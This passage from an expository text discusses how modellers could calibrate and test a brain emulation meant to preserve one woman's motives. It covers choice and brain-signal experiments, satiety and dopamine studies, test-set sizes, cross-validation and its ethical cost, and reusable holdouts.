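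A rough substitute for the average is to calibrate the emulation to the responses of the woman's neighbours as a control. If the emulation could match nine neighbours as closely as it matches her, it would resemble the tunable model with ten outcomes. This doesn't give a proper probability, but a laboratory could do it in practice.

A failure to match the recordings after calibration is stronger evidence than a match. Suppose an emulation with the woman's motives would match her recordings after calibration 99 per cent of the time, and one with the wrong motives 90 per cent of the time. A match favours the right motives by only 1.1 to one. A failure favours the wrong motives by ten to one, because an emulation with the wrong motives fails 10 per cent of the time and one with the right motives only 1 per cent.

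A failed fit is strong evidence of wrong motives only if the calibration method is reliable. If the search for good parameters also fails 30 per cent of the time whatever the emulation's motives, the overall failure rate is about 31 per cent with the right motives and 37 per cent with the wrong ones, so a failure favours wrong motives by only 1.2 to one. Modellers should therefore test the search on synthetic brains and check the forward model before they attribute a mismatch to the emulation's motives.

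### Claims about motives that survive double use

Whether the fitted recordings can support a claim depends on what the claim is.

| Claim | Support from the fitted recordings | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The emulation can reproduce her recorded value signals | strong | The mismatch is no larger than her own variation between viewings |
| The effect of hunger, $g$, is about 2 | good, if the equation is right | Her hunger varied independently of other influences on value |
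| One design accounts for her signals better than another | sometimes good | Modellers can average over the settings or correct for flexibility |
| The emulation lacks her motives | strong, if calibration fails | The search and the forward model are reliable |
| The emulation would want what she would want in new circumstances | usually weak | Calibration had little freedom to create the match |

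The last claim matters most for preserving her motivation, and its support depends on how much the modellers could adjust. Suppose her wiring map fixed everything except one positive number that multiplies the emulation's value signals for all sixty snacks. Calibration could make every signal stronger or weaker, but could not change their order, such as by moving chocolate above crackers. If the emulation then ranked the snacks as her brain did, the ranking would be evidence about her tastes, even though all sixty responses had helped to set that number. If the modellers could instead adjust the signal for each snack separately, they could produce any ranking, so the agreement would provide no evidence about her tastes.

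## Which recordings should be held out to check motivation?

A person's motives show both in their choices and in their brain activity as they consider the options. Modellers could calibrate the emulation to the choices and test it on the brain signals, or do the reverse. They also have to decide which situations to save for testing, such as a heavy meal or an offer that pays off only in six months. Nobody has yet had to make these decisions for a real emulation, so any answer has to draw on experiments run for other purposes.

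### Choices or brain signals

Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, started from choices and looked for matching brain signals. Ten people repeatedly chose between money now and money later, with delays of up to 180 days. After each paid session they rolled dice to select four trials, and received whatever they had chosen on those. Kable and Glimcher used the choices to estimate each person's discount rate $k$, which measures how fast a reward loses value as the delay grows:

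$$\text{subjective value} = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here $A$ is the amount and $D$ is the delay in days. The promise of $40 in 50 days is worth about $27 now to someone with a $k$ of 0.01, but less than $7 to someone with a $k$ of 0.1.

They then searched for brain regions whose BOLD signal rose and fell with these values, and found them in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, on the midline towards the back of the brain. The regression could stretch the predicted curve or move it up or down, but the person's choices determined the curve's shape. Modellers could test an emulation in the same way, by calibrating it to a person's choices and then fitting only the scale and baseline of its predictions to the recorded brain signal.

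The experiment is weaker evidence that a particular person's signals can be predicted on another day. Kable and Glimcher estimated each person's discount rate from choices made in the same scanning sessions. When they repeated the analysis with the same discount rate for everybody ($k$ = 0.01), the cluster of matching activity in the medial prefrontal cortex grew from 2,900 to 5,507 cubic millimetres. The main posterior cingulate cluster shrank from 1,450 to 200, and no sizeable striatal cluster remained. Cluster size is a crude measure of fit, but a match in the medial prefrontal cortex alone would have been poor evidence that a model had one person's patience rather than another's.

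Alec Smith and colleagues (2014) worked in the opposite direction, using brain activity recorded while people passively viewed foods to predict what the same people later chose. Such predictions can be only modestly accurate. Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012), in *Appearance Matters*, predicted choices between two food packages with up to 61.2 per cent accuracy, when guessing would be right about half the time. Their successful predictions used a frontal region and a visual one. The striatum responded more strongly to preferred packages, but they did not single it out for prediction.

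If an emulation is calibrated to brain signals, choices from the same session would be a fairly weak test of it. Researchers identify value signals by their agreement with choices, so an emulation that reproduces the woman's signals for sixty snacks will probably reproduce many of her choices among them. Calibrating to choices and testing on signals is more demanding, because many mechanisms could produce the same choices, and the calibration would not favour the one that produces her signals.

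The test should compare how the signal changes from one option to another as well as its strength, though, because an emulation could have a signal of the right strength and still be far too impatient. *Mesolimbic dopamine D2 receptors and neural representations of subjective value* reports no significant correlation between people's discounting and the strength of their value signals in any of four regions. The estimate for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was −0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.64 to 0.14, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

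It is probably better to calibrate on both choices and brain signals recorded under ordinary conditions, and to hold out both kinds of recording from changed conditions. Her choices are closer to what her family would want preserved, while the signals can help show where a wrong choice came from. Modellers would have to hold out whole sessions. If they calibrated on her choices from a session and tested on its signals, the emulation would already have much of the information it needed to predict them.

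### A model trained only on choices

The largest attempt to go from choices to brain signals is an AI model called Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The researchers started with Llama, Meta's language model, and trained a small set of added parameters to better predict people's responses. They held out a tenth of the participants. Centaur typically gave these people's actual responses a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for specialised psychological models.

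Binz and colleagues then asked whether training on choices had also made Centaur's internal activity more like a brain's. They used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a learning task, with cover stories that weren't in Centaur's training data. For each person and brain region, they fitted a regression on two blocks of scanning to predict the BOLD signal from Centaur's internal activity, then tested it on a third block. Centaur's activity predicted the signals better than Llama's did at every layer they compared.

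This is proper held-out testing, but it is a lenient test for an emulation because the regression can use activity from anywhere in the layer. An emulation could pass even if its value signals were in the wrong part of the brain. Its simulated striatum should match the woman's real striatum through a forward model that the modellers fixed beforehand, with no new regression fitted between them.

A better match to brain signals may also have little to do with motives. Binz and colleagues found that training a model on choices improved its predictions of brain activity in five people reading sentences unrelated to those choices. The correlation rose by only 0.007, and the gain was not significant at any single layer.

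Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers object that a model can predict people's choices without making them in the way people do. Binz and colleagues partly addressed this objection by running Centaur on its own responses instead of a person's earlier ones. In one gambling task it earned an average of 54.1 points, close to people's 52.8, and explored unfamiliar options about as much as they did. Modellers should also test an emulation this way, because one that receives the woman's real choices at every step can use them to correct itself. But similar scores and habits don't show that a model chooses in the way people do. Centaur is also a model of people in general, and Binz and colleagues note that their data contain little information about individual differences.

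Calibrating on brain signals has a similar problem. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* describes three vision models, each trained on one person's fMRI responses to pictures. Each model became better at matching that person's scans, but also other people's scans and scalp EEG recordings, so at least part of the improvement was not specific to that person.

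Value signals could become popular training data. *Human brain data* (2026) suggests using brain signals of reward, value and confidence to help align AI models with human preferences. Developers who trained on these signals would need other signals for testing.

### After eating one food to satiety

A recording made while the woman is hungry could show that an emulation lacks appetite. Letting her eat as much as she wants of a single food is a more precise test, because other foods then serve as a control. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes a neuron in a macaque's orbitofrontal cortex that responded to the taste of glucose. As the monkey drank glucose until it was full, the response gradually fell to zero. The neuron's response to blackcurrant juice hardly changed, and the monkey still wanted the juice.

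People show a similar effect. Jay Gottfried and colleagues (2003) taught people to associate pictures with food smells, then fed them one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. According to *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, BOLD responses in the amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex fell for pictures that predicted that food's smell. Vivian Valentin and colleagues (2007) extended the approach to actions and found that orbitofrontal activity during a choice depended on whether the person still wanted the food that choice would bring.

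Suppose the woman values chocolate and crisps at 5 each before a meal of chocolate. Afterwards she values chocolate at 1 but still values crisps at 5. An emulation with one general appetite might lower both to 3. Its average would match hers, but it would have no preference between the two foods, while she would prefer the crisps.

Where the change occurs also matters. *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* contrasts satiety's effects in that region with their absence from earlier stages of taste processing, including the taste area of the insula. If a meal weakens the emulation's responses at every stage, the modellers may have reproduced an impaired ability to taste chocolate rather than a reduced desire for it.

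The held-out recordings should include the person's choices as well as her ratings. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes an experiment in which researchers disrupted the orbitofrontal network indirectly by applying magnetic stimulation to the side of the frontal lobes. Afterwards, people kept choosing pictures that predicted the smell of a food they had just eaten their fill of, although the stimulation didn't affect their ratings of the smells. An emulation with the same fault would correctly report that it was tired of chocolate but keep choosing it.

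*What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* describes a design that modellers could adapt. People chose between strong and weak versions of two food smells before and after a meal. When hungry, they found both smells pleasant and preferred the strong versions. This choice gives a simple measure of wanting for each food without requiring anyone to rate a feeling numerically.

### Learning under a dopamine drug

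Researchers can use drugs to test how strongly rewards shape what a person does next. In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006) gave 13 people L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and 13 others haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Another 13 took a placebo. In a brain scanner, participants learned by trial and error which of two abstract symbols to choose. In the gain condition, one symbol won £1 on 80 per cent of trials and the other on 20 per cent. In the loss condition, the symbols lost £1 at the same rates.

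The L-DOPA group won an average of £66.70 and the haloperidol group £61.00. Their losses, £26.70 and £28.90, did not differ significantly. The striatum's response to the difference between actual and expected reward was also larger under L-DOPA than under haloperidol, but only in the gain condition.

Pessiglione and colleagues then converted the size of the striatal response into money. If winning £1 counted as £1 in the placebo group, it counted as £1.29 under L-DOPA and £0.71 under haloperidol. They entered these amounts as the reward $R$ in a simple learning model. After each choice, the model updates the expected value $Q$ of the chosen symbol:

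$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha (R - Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one outcome moves the expectation, and $R$ is zero when the person wins nothing. The model chooses symbol A over symbol B with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_A - Q_B)/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the choices more random. After long experience of both symbols, their expected values would be about $0.8R$ and $0.2R$. With an invented $\beta$ of 0.3, the model would choose the better symbol 93 per cent of the time under L-DOPA and 81 per cent under haloperidol.

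The model reproduced the drugs' effects on real choices when only $R$ differed between the groups. This is close to the test that an emulation needs, because Pessiglione and colleagues took the size of the effect from brain signals and checked it against the choices. The choices were not fully held out, since the researchers had used all the groups' choices to set $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were the same for everyone, so they could not have created the difference between the drugs.

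An emulation that leaves out dopamine would predict no change. One in which dopamine makes the person keener on everything would probably predict better avoidance of losses as well as larger winnings, which did not happen. The loss condition therefore serves as a control.

The same test would be harder to use on one woman, because the study compared groups of different people. Its standard errors imply that winnings within the haloperidol group had a standard deviation of about £7.60, more than the £5.70 gap between the groups. A single session on a drug might therefore show no clear effect even if the drug worked as expected. She would need several sessions, some with a placebo, and new symbols each time so that she couldn't rely on what she had learned before.

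The modellers would also need to simulate the drug. Pessiglione and colleagues caution that nobody knows exactly how these drugs affected different dopamine receptors, or dopamine neurons' bursts as opposed to their background firing. If the emulation failed, the error might be in its simulated L-DOPA rather than its motives. The modellers could reduce this problem by setting the drug's properties from other people's data before they looked at hers.

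### When nobody asks what she likes

In most of these experiments, people knew that the researchers wanted to learn about their preferences. But people's wants also affect them when they are doing something else, such as when they notice a cake in a shop window while looking for the bus stop. Lebreton and colleagues (2009), in *An automatic valuation system in the human brain*, scanned people as they looked at faces, houses and paintings. They rated how pleasant some pictures were and how old the subjects of others were. After the scan, they saw the pictures in pairs and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Activity in the same brain regions reflected their preferences for all three kinds of picture, even when they were judging age.

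Electrode recordings support this. *Testing the core properties of the Brain Valuation System* describes recordings from 36 people with epilepsy, who rated foods, faces and paintings for age or for how much they liked them. The properties of the value signals listed in the resulting paper, Lopez-Persem, Bastin and colleagues (2020), *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system*, include automaticity, meaning that the signals appeared even when people weren't asked for a value judgement, and generality, meaning that they appeared for different kinds of item.

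Modellers could calibrate an emulation on sessions in which the woman rated what she liked, and hold out a session in which she judged age. This would catch an emulation that calculates a value only when someone asks for one. Such an emulation might answer every question about its tastes correctly but never start anything by itself. If she tends to find younger faces more attractive, an emulation could match her signal by responding to age, so the modellers should include old faces that she likes and young ones that she doesn't.

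Passive viewing and paying for something may also involve different signals. A Duke Health article on a study of men viewing women's faces reports two value signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one reflecting the value of the current experience and the other how much the viewer would pay to have it again. A test limited to viewing might not detect that an emulation enjoys looking at paintings as much as the woman did but wouldn't make even a small effort to see one.

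### Goods that the calibration never included

The modellers should hold out at least one whole category, rather than some snacks, some faces and some paintings. Otherwise, the emulation will have had calibration data from every category. An emulation that has learned to value sweetness and large portions will probably do well on new snacks, but those features won't help it with a painting.

Value signals for different goods appear in the same brain regions, which suggests some transfer between categories, but the transfer may be incomplete. In research reported by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Teresa Pegors and colleagues compared how people judge the beauty of faces and places. Brain activity for the two mostly overlapped but differed in some regions. An emulation could therefore have a sound general value system but inaccurate inputs from, say, the regions that assess places, and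 a test on faces would miss this.

Transfer from one kind of judgement to another is also worth testing. *Valence Encoding Signals in the Human Amygdala and the Willingness to Eat* describes patterns of amygdala activity that distinguished pleasant from unpleasant foods when people rated them. The same patterns later appeared when people decided whether to eat a food, and the researchers confirmed the finding with a separate set of pictures. The modellers could similarly calibrate on the woman's ratings of foods and test on her decisions about whether to eat them, although foods would then no longer be a new category for the emulation.

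### Delay, effort, risk and other people

Most things worth wanting have a cost, and people differ in how they trade one against the other. Imagine that the value of an offer to the woman is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD} - cE + wB$$

where $E$ is the effort it requires and $B$ is its benefit to someone else. Her dislike of effort is $c$, and $w$ is how much she cares about the other person. If every calibration recording involves an immediate, effortless and certain reward for herself, the recordings leave $k$, $c$, $w$ and her attitude to risk undetermined, just as the after-lunch recordings left the effect of hunger.

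If the modellers hold out every choice that involves delay, $k$ will keep its default value unless the wiring map happens to determine it, and the emulation will probably fail for lack of data. If they calibrate on all of those choices, they will have none left for testing. They can avoid both problems by calibrating on part of the range of delays and testing beyond it.

For example, suppose the woman discounts money according to Kable and Glimcher's formula with a $k$ of 0.02, so she values $60 in 10 days at $50. An emulation that discounts by a constant percentage per day can match this value exactly if the rate is about 1.8 per cent. But she values $60 in 180 days at about $13, while the emulation values it at $2.25. If they could choose between $8 now and $60 in 180 days, the emulation would take the $8 and she would wait, but a test at 10 days would not reveal this difference.

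Kable and Glimcher faced this problem in practice. Their formula fitted people's choices better than discounting by a constant percentage. But the sum of a fast and a slow constant-percentage decline fitted about as well, despite implying a different structure. Choices at unusually long delays might help separate such models.

Choices may also be the better test for decisions about delay. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* notes that many brain regions are involved in these decisions, with no agreement on what each contributes. In *Multi-areal neural dynamics encode human decision making*, Overton, Moxon and colleagues could predict individual choices under uncertainty from electrode recordings in neurosurgical patients, but the relevant activity was spread over many regions, so modellers who tested only one could easily miss an error elsewhere.

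To test concern for other people, the modellers could copy the design of *Other People's Money*, in which people chose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for an anonymous participant. Earlier studies had linked the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to the value of options in both kinds of decision. Because an anonymous stranger is unlike the people who matter most to the woman, the modellers could calibrate on her choices for strangers and hold out her choices for her sister. To pass, the emulation would have to draw on memories of the sister and care about her roughly as much as the woman did.

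### The same session, months later

Calibration data from a single week may reflect a temporary mood, a cold or worry about money. A repeat session some months later can show whether the emulation has treated these as permanent traits of the woman.

Some preferences seem stable enough for this. Kable and Glimcher's participants had relatively steady discount rates over periods of up to about 150 days. But Kable and Glimcher scanned only people whose rates were stable in two preliminary sessions, and excluded two other volunteers. The stability in the preliminary sessions is therefore partly a result of selection. The later scanning sessions are better evidence of stability, but only for people who had already seemed consistent.

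The woman may also have changed between sessions, in which case even a perfect emulation of her earlier self would mispredict some of her later responses. To set a standard that allows for this, the modellers could measure how well her responses in the first session predict those in the second. If the correlation is 0.7, an emulation whose predictions reach 0.65 is doing well, provided that a model of her neighbour does much worse.

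### Value, or something that comes with it?

The neuroscientist John O'Doherty (2014) warned that a brain signal that rises with value may represent something else. People pay closer attention to things they want and look at them longer. A large reward is more striking than a small one, and people are often surer of their judgement when they strongly like or dislike something. Matching such a signal, like matching the insula, would be poor evidence that an emulation likes what the woman likes.

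Unpleasant items help because they separate qualities that usually go together.

| Item | Value | Salience (how striking it is) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite chocolate | 2 | 2 |
| Plain cracker | 0 | 0 |
| Sour milk | −2 | 2 |

If the modellers record only responses to chocolate and crackers, they can't tell value from salience. If they also record responses to sour milk, a value signal should be lowest for the milk, while a salience signal should be as high for the milk as for the chocolate.

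Confidence should be treated the same way. Lopez-Persem and colleagues found that value signals in the brain reflected both value and confidence. Let $v$ be how much the woman likes an item, and suppose her confidence rises with $v^2$, because she is surest about items she strongly likes or dislikes. For five items with values of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the correlation between $v$ and $v^2$ is 0.96, so it is hard to separate their effects in the recordings. For items with values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is zero. A faithful emulation should then reproduce both parts of the signal, since both are part of her brain's response.

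Results from experiments with unpleasant items differ by brain region. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* reviews an experiment that combined pleasant and unpleasant smells with high and low intensity. The amygdala responded to intensity, while the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex responded more to pleasant smells. In *Brain systems for assessing facial attractiveness*, the right amygdala responded more to very attractive and very unattractive faces than to average ones, which also looks like a response to salience.

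But at a finer scale the amygdala distinguishes good from bad. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* reports that smell-sensitive neurons in the amygdala responded more to smells people liked than to ones they disliked. In monkeys, researchers have also swapped what pictures predict, so that a picture that used to predict a drink now predicted an unpleasant puff of air. According to *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge*, activity in the amygdala quickly changed to reflect each picture's new meaning. The pictures themselves stayed the same, so their appearance could not explain the change. An average over the whole amygdala may therefore look like salience even though individual neurons carry value. Modellers who have only such an average should not use it as evidence about what the woman likes.

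Loss trials also need careful design. When Pessiglione and colleagues' participants saw the symbols, the ventral striatum responded more to both the gain pair and the loss pair than to a neutral pair. This could reflect salience or, as Pessiglione and colleagues suggest, value, because a person who expects to avoid a loss has something to look forward to. Including an unavoidable loss would help to distinguish the two explanations, because it is still salient but offers nothing to look forward to.

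The striatum seems to track value more clearly when people learn an outcome. In a card-guessing game that *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* also reviews, the striatum responded most strongly to winning money, less to a neutral result and least to losing money. *The drive to strive* likewise concludes from monkey experiments that orbitofrontal and amygdala neurons reflect subjective value and not just attention.

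Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) raise the more radical possibility that the brain may not compute value at all. An animal could learn directly what to do in each situation, or compare options feature by feature, without giving each option a number on a common scale. Its choices could still look as if it had maximised such a number.

If they are right, modellers should interpret a match to a "value signal" more carefully, but could still use the tests. The woman would still prefer crisps after a meal of chocolate, and wait six months for $60 instead of taking $8. A faithful emulation has to make the same choices, whatever process produces them in her brain. It should also reproduce her recorded activity, whatever that activity represents. So the objection is a strong reason to hold out choices along with brain signals, and to give the choices more weight when judging what she wants.

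### Commitments held for years

Laboratory tests can only cover choices that a laboratory can offer. The longest delay in Kable and Glimcher's experiment was 180 days, but a woman may have spent twenty years staying sober, caring for a disabled brother or keeping a religious vow. Researchers can't give her a real opportunity to abandon such a commitment while she is in a scanner. They can ask her to imagine doing so, but her brain's response may be a poor guide to what she would do when tired and tempted.

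Letters, bank records and testimony from people who knew her contain some evidence about such commitments. The modellers could hold this evidence out too, but the emulation may remember the same events. If it remembers that she stayed sober, it can truthfully say so without wanting to stay sober itself. A better test would be to see what it does over several years when it is free to break the commitment. But by then it will have had experiences she never had, so if it breaks the commitment, nobody will know whether she would have done the same.

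### Dividing one woman's recordings

Suppose the woman agrees to a year of sessions, some with choices for real money and food. The allocation below is a proposal, not an established practice. Where possible, it uses some data on each main influence on her motives to calibrate the emulation, and holds out sessions that extend or combine those influences in new ways. "Testing" means the modellers hold out both the choices and the brain signals from a session.

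| Recording | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, plus simple flashes and sounds | Calibration | Sets the forward model without using any value signals |
| Ratings of and choices among snacks after lunch | Calibration | Provides plenty of ordinary data on her tastes |
| New snacks after lunch, on another day | Testing | If the emulation fails this easy test, failures on the harder ones will be difficult to interpret |
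| Snacks after a missed meal | Calibration | Otherwise the effect of hunger would keep its default value |
| Two foods, before and after eating one of them to satiety | Testing | Her desire should fall for the food she ate much more than for the other |
| Pleasant and unpleasant smells, each strong and weak | Calibration | Separates value from intensity and salience |
| Small losses of money, some of them unavoidable | Testing | Checks that separation with a different kind of unpleasant outcome |
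| Learning for gains and losses, without a drug | Calibration | Sets how quickly she learns from rewards and losses |
| The same task with new symbols, on L-DOPA and on placebo | Testing | Checks whether dopamine has the right effect on gains, and little on losses |
| Judging the age of faces | Testing | Checks for value signals when nobody asks what she likes |
| Choices among paintings | Testing | Keeps one whole category of goods out of the calibration |
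| Money after delays of up to 50 days, and money for moderate effort | Calibration | Sets her patience and her dislike of effort separately |
| Money after 180 days, and offers that combine delay with effort | Testing | Exposes formulas that work only within the calibrated range |
| Gambles with moderate odds | Calibration | Sets her attitude to risk |
| Gambles with a small chance of a large loss | Testing | Checks her attitude to risk outside the familiar range |
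| Choices that benefit a stranger | Calibration | Sets her general concern for other people |
| Choices that benefit her sister | Testing | Checks whether her memories of a particular person affect what she wants |
| A short version of the snack, delay and learning tasks, six months later | Testing | Separates her lasting preferences from the mood of one week |

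## How much should be held out, and how is it kept independent?

Modellers can't use the recordings they hold out for calibration, and a single person can supply only so many. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, notes that people tire in the scanner and get used to the task, which limits how much data each can provide. Zanichelli and colleagues say that data sets combining the structure and activity of one individual's brain are exceptionally rare. But holding out too little data makes the test result very imprecise.

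### The price of a small test

The random error in a calibrated parameter usually shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. If the modellers hold out 20 of the woman's 60 snack responses, the error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{60/40}$, or about 22 per cent. Calibration suffers much more if those 20 include every response they recorded when she was hungry, because they then have no data to fit the effect of hunger and it stays at its default value.

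Now suppose the emulation's value signals have a correlation of $r = 0.5$ with hers on $n$ held-out trials. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a way to calculate which true correlations are compatible with such a result. He converted $r$ into a number $z$ whose error depends almost entirely on $n$:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

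A correlation of 0.5 gives a $z$ of 0.549. With 30 trials the standard error is 0.192, so the 95 per cent interval for $z$ runs from 0.172 to 0.927, which converts back to a correlation between 0.17 and 0.73. With only 20 trials, the interval for the correlation runs from 0.07 to 0.77, which is too wide to tell whether the emulation is excellent or nearly useless.

Varoquaux found similar imprecision in predictions with two possible answers, such as which of two pictures a person is looking at. He trained classifiers on simulated data, estimated their accuracy on data left out of the training, and then measured it on 10,000 new cases. From these simulations and from real brain scans, he worked out rough margins that should contain the error in the accuracy estimate about nine times in ten.

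| Independent test trials | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 | Varoquaux's margin for the percentage of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.17 to 0.73 | ±15 points |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | ±10 points |
| 300 | 0.41 to 0.58 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | ±3 points |

One person's trials are rarely independent, though. If 300 trials come from ten sessions, and the emulation's errors within a session have a correlation of just 0.1, the trials give an estimate of its average error about as precise as 77 independent trials would. For tests that depend on the woman's bodily state, the number of sessions matters more than the number of trials, because sixty choices after a meal of chocolate still show the effect of only one meal.

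A method is also more likely to pass a small test by luck. Varoquaux took one person's scans from an experiment with pictures of faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every second session, so that no method should have scored above 50 per cent except by luck. He then tried almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44 to 52 per cent. The best score rose to 57 per cent with six sessions and 71 per cent with four. A team that tried several reasonable analyses of four sessions and reported only the best one could therefore have reported a score well above chance from data with no real effect.

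Varoquaux recommends pooling data from many people, but other people's recordings can't show whether an emulation has this woman's tastes. The modellers can learn more from her trials by comparing two emulations on the same ones. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) cites earlier research that found comparing two models easier, in some respects, than measuring the error of either. For example, suppose her emulation predicts 76 of her 100 choices and an emulation of her neighbour predicts 64. If each score has a margin of error of 10 points, their ranges overlap. But if the emulations disagreed on only 20 choices, hers must have been right on 16 of them. That would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if neither was better.

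To decide how large a test should be, the modellers can start with the smallest difference that would matter to them. Suppose a neighbour's emulation is known to reach a correlation of 0.5 with the woman's signals, and they hope that hers reaches 0.65. They would need about 157 independent trials for an 80 per cent chance of showing that hers is better. All ten kinds of recording held out in the proposed allocation would need about 1,570 trials, which she could complete in less than four and a half hours at ten seconds each. Tests that use meals or drug sessions would take much longer, because each meal or session may provide little more than one independent result, so no fixed share of the data, such as a fifth, can be right for every test.

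### Cross-validation needs extra emulations

With the woman's 60 responses, cross-validation might go like this:

1. Divide the responses at random into ten groups of six, called folds.
2. Calibrate an emulation on 54 responses and use it to predict the six in the remaining fold.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, with a newly calibrated emulation each time.
4. Average the errors over all 60 responses.
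5. Calibrate a final emulation on all 60.

Nobody has tested the final emulation. The average error comes from the other ten, each of which had slightly less data. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with bell-curve noise and a given set of stimuli, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's true error. In that setting, cross-validating on a different set of responses to the same stimuli would be just as informative about the final model. Cross-validation is better at estimating the average error of all the models that the same method would produce from similar data sets.

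The proof doesn't cover emulations, which are far from linear. But the distinction matters to a family, who will live with one particular emulation and gain little from knowing the average quality of the method that produced it.

Bates and colleagues also found that the usual margins of error can be much too narrow. In a simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. Each case helps train most of the models and tests one of them, so the errors in different folds are related. Their corrected method repeats cross-validation over many random splits, which requires training many more models.

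The extra models take a little computing time for a regression, but an extra emulation might be a subject with interests of its own. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat emulated animals. BioEdge quotes him as saying that people should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he says that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged human emulations that people would have a duty to look after. Researchers might not be allowed to switch these emulations off, and it is unclear whether they could store them while trying to make a better version.

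On this view, ten-fold cross-validation could create ten dependants before the final emulation exists. Sandberg suggests that destroying an emulation and restoring it from a backup might be less bad than an ordinary death, since it would lose only its most recent memories. Each of the ten emulations has slightly different settings, so none is a backup of another. But any two share 48 of their 54 calibration responses and might be very alike, so it is hard to say how much would be lost by deleting one.

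In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) points out that emulations would be extremely vulnerable even if nobody made them suffer, because their survival would depend on whoever controlled their hardware. They also couldn't have agreed to this before they existed. He concludes that protecting them is mainly a task for institutions and less a matter of individual ethics.

Calibration raises the same problem, because each trial setting of the parameters requires running a slightly different emulation. Ten-fold cross-validation requires about ten calibrations, while a single held-out set requires one. Modellers could reasonably limit cross-validation to isolated parts, such as the forward model or a small patch of visual cortex, and use a single held-out set for the whole brain.

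### Recalibrating after a successful test

If an emulation calibrated on 40 responses passes a test on the other 20, the modellers might want to recalibrate it on all 60. This would reduce the random error in its parameters by about 18 per cent, but the recalibrated emulation would not itself have been tested.

If an emulation calibrated on 40 responses passes validation, and the modellers then recalibrate it on all 60 without changing anything else, the pass still provides some evidence about their method. It suggests that the method can produce an accurate emulation from 40 responses, and the method should usually do better with 60. Bates and colleagues found that, in linear regression, this kind of recalibration makes the usual margin of error slightly too small, but not by enough to be a major worry in practice.

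This reassurance assumes that similar data lead to similar models, which may be false for an emulation. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly networks, for example, performed almost equally well whether their preferred direction was correct or reversed. If very different parameters also perform almost equally well in an emulation, recalibrating it with twenty more responses could produce a very different set.

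The modellers can check for such a jump without new recordings by offering both emulations the same large set of choices and counting how often they disagree. If the emulations disagree on 2 per cent of the choices, their accuracy on choices of that kind can't differ by more than 2 percentage points. So if the tested emulation would match the woman on 80 per cent of them, the new one would match her on 78 to 82 per cent. The set should include choices made when hungry or tired, in case the recalibration changed something that ordinary choices don't reveal.

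If the two emulations often disagree, the earlier pass is poor evidence about the new one, which then needs its own test. When the expected gain in accuracy is small, keeping the emulation that passed is safer.

### How a test set wears out

Held-out recordings also become less useful for validation when builders reuse them. If an emulation fails and the builders revise it and test it again on the same recordings, those recordings gradually become calibration data, as the field potentials did in the Allen Institute's mouse model. This can happen even if the builders see only the overall score, because they can use it to choose their revisions.

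On a test of 30 two-option choices with a pass mark of 20, an emulation that chooses at random has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the builders submit 20 different emulations that all choose at random, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

Reuse can make much larger test sets unreliable too. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly be more than 50 per cent accurate. They simulated an analyst who found attributes correlated with the label in the training cases, kept only those with a similar correlation in the held-out cases, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be more than 63 per cent accurate on both sets.

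Checking each attribute against the held-out cases is the same mistake as using the test runs to help choose voxels, even if the check seems like a sensible precaution.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst consult held-out data many times without overfitting to them. The analyst has full access to the training data but can reach the held-out data only through the algorithm. Each question must have an average between 0 and 1 as its answer, such as the share of a person's choices that a model predicts correctly. For each question, the algorithm does the following:

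1. It calculates the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it has added some random noise, it returns the training average.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is used up, it answers no more questions.

If a model is not overfitted, the analyst usually learns only that its two averages are close. The noise hides the contribution of any single held-out case. This idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing its members.

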